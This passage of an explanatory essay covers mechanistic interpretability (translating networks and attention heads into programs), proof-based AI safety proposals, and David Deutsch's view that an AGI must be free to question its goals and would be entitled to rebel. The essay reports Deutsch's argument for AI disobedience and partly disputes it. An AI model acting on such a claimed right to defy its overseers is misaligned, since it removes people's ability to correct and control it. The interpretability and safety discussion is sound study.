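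In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states fell into four tight clusters. The program encoded the clusters as two bits, the digit to write down and the digit to carry. It could then list what the network does in every case and search for the shortest matching rules. Each step of binary addition combines one digit from each number with the carry from the previous step. The digit to write is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and the digit to carry is 1 if at least two are. The result is a short Python program that a person can read and another program can test.

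Hidden states can also stand for whole numbers on a stretched scale. If they take the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the program can rewrite the values as 1, 2, 4 and 5.

The method solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote programs directly from examples, solved 30, including some that the method didn't. Neither solved the remaining 19. Michaud and colleagues had discarded any task that a network couldn't learn perfectly, so all 30 of the method's failures came from the translation. The method needs hidden states that work like bits or whole numbers, which a network that recognises faces is unlikely to have. It also tries every way of matching clusters to bits, and the number of ways rises from 24 for two bits to 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

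*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) translated parts of much larger networks into programs that approximate them. A transformer contains many attention heads, each of which helps determine how much the network draws on other words when it processes a given word. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of which words a head drew on in some simple children's stories, and asked for a program that would draw on the same words. They did this for all 1,664 heads in four language models, at a total cost of about $150.

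To score a program, the researchers compared its weights with the attention head's. They added up the smaller weight in each pair and divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives three words weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program gives all its weight to the first, the score is 0.7/1.3, or 54 per cent. When they picked the best program in the library for each head, the average score was 69 per cent for GPT-2 and 79 per cent for a Llama model with about three billion parameters. BERT, which uses later words as well as earlier ones, was harder to imitate.

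When the programs replaced a quarter of the heads, perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, rose by as little as 16 per cent. The models did about as well as before on question-answering tests with 30 to 40 per cent of their heads replaced. But many of the heads that are easiest to imitate attend mainly to the first word and may contribute little. In TinyLlama, deleting the best-matched heads did no more damage than replacing them, until about a quarter were gone. The programs also reproduced only which words a head attends to. The rest of the network was unchanged and still determined how those words were used.

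So far, people have translated tiny networks into programs exactly, but parts of large networks only approximately. An approximation helps show what a part generally does, but it may leave out what people checking for safety are looking for. A program that matches a network on 99.9 per cent of ordinary text could still miss something the network does only in rare circumstances.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose a method that doesn't require translating the network. An AI system would have to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe, and people would reject the action if a checker found a fault in the proof. Lean can similarly certify a proof without anyone understanding the mind that found it. But a proof about the world guarantees safety only if its assumptions are true. For example, a program might be proven never to raise a drawbridge while its sensor detects a car, but it could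 still raise the bridge under a motorcyclist the sensor missed. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a similar doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who says that even a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

### A mind with a right to disobey

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch rejects the aim of controlling what an AGI thinks. He considers a machine that can create explanations a person. It must be able to question any idea, including its goals, and nobody can prove in advance what it will never think. Programmers improve a chess program by confining its search more narrowly to winning, but an AGI could decide to play for an interesting position or invent another game. He thinks that building an AGI that couldn't help playing chess would be as wrong as raising a child who couldn't choose a path in life, and that such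 a machine would be entitled to rebel.

Deutsch expects free AGIs to be as dangerous as people are, and would manage the danger the same way, by giving them full rights and membership of an open society. He doesn't think faster hardware would make them a special threat, because people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. That may be true eventually, but today only computers can be sped up with faster chips. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 also count against the idea that new explanations require freedom to choose one's goals, since AI systems contributed to them while working on problems that people had set. Deutsch could reply that those systems weren't yet people, but then they would show how much creative work people can get from machines without creating a person.

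Deutsch's argument rules out training an AGI towards a fixed objective, and he is even more opposed to evolving one. He says that evolving an AGI from a population of simulated apes would be the most immoral experiment in history, because nobody knows how to do it without causing vast suffering. In the interview *David Deutsch*, Patel asked why the experimenters couldn't stop the simulation once a general intelligence appeared. Deutsch answered that the suffering would already have started. He thinks our ancestors first used creativity to copy one another's customs. This took all their creative capacity, so they invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years. Experimenters who waited for signs of invention would therefore stop the simulation far too late.

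This account of human origins is a conjecture, and nobody knows whether simulated creatures would feel anything. Anyone who thinks ordinary animals can suffer has a reason to object much sooner, because a simulation that began with the first nervous systems would contain far more animals than people. The objection hardly applies to most evolutionary algorithms, such as the one that bred Hillis's sorting programs, because their candidates are nothing like animals. The design route isn't entirely free of the problem, because Turing's experimenter would discard the child machines that learned badly, and some of the later ones might be able to suffer.
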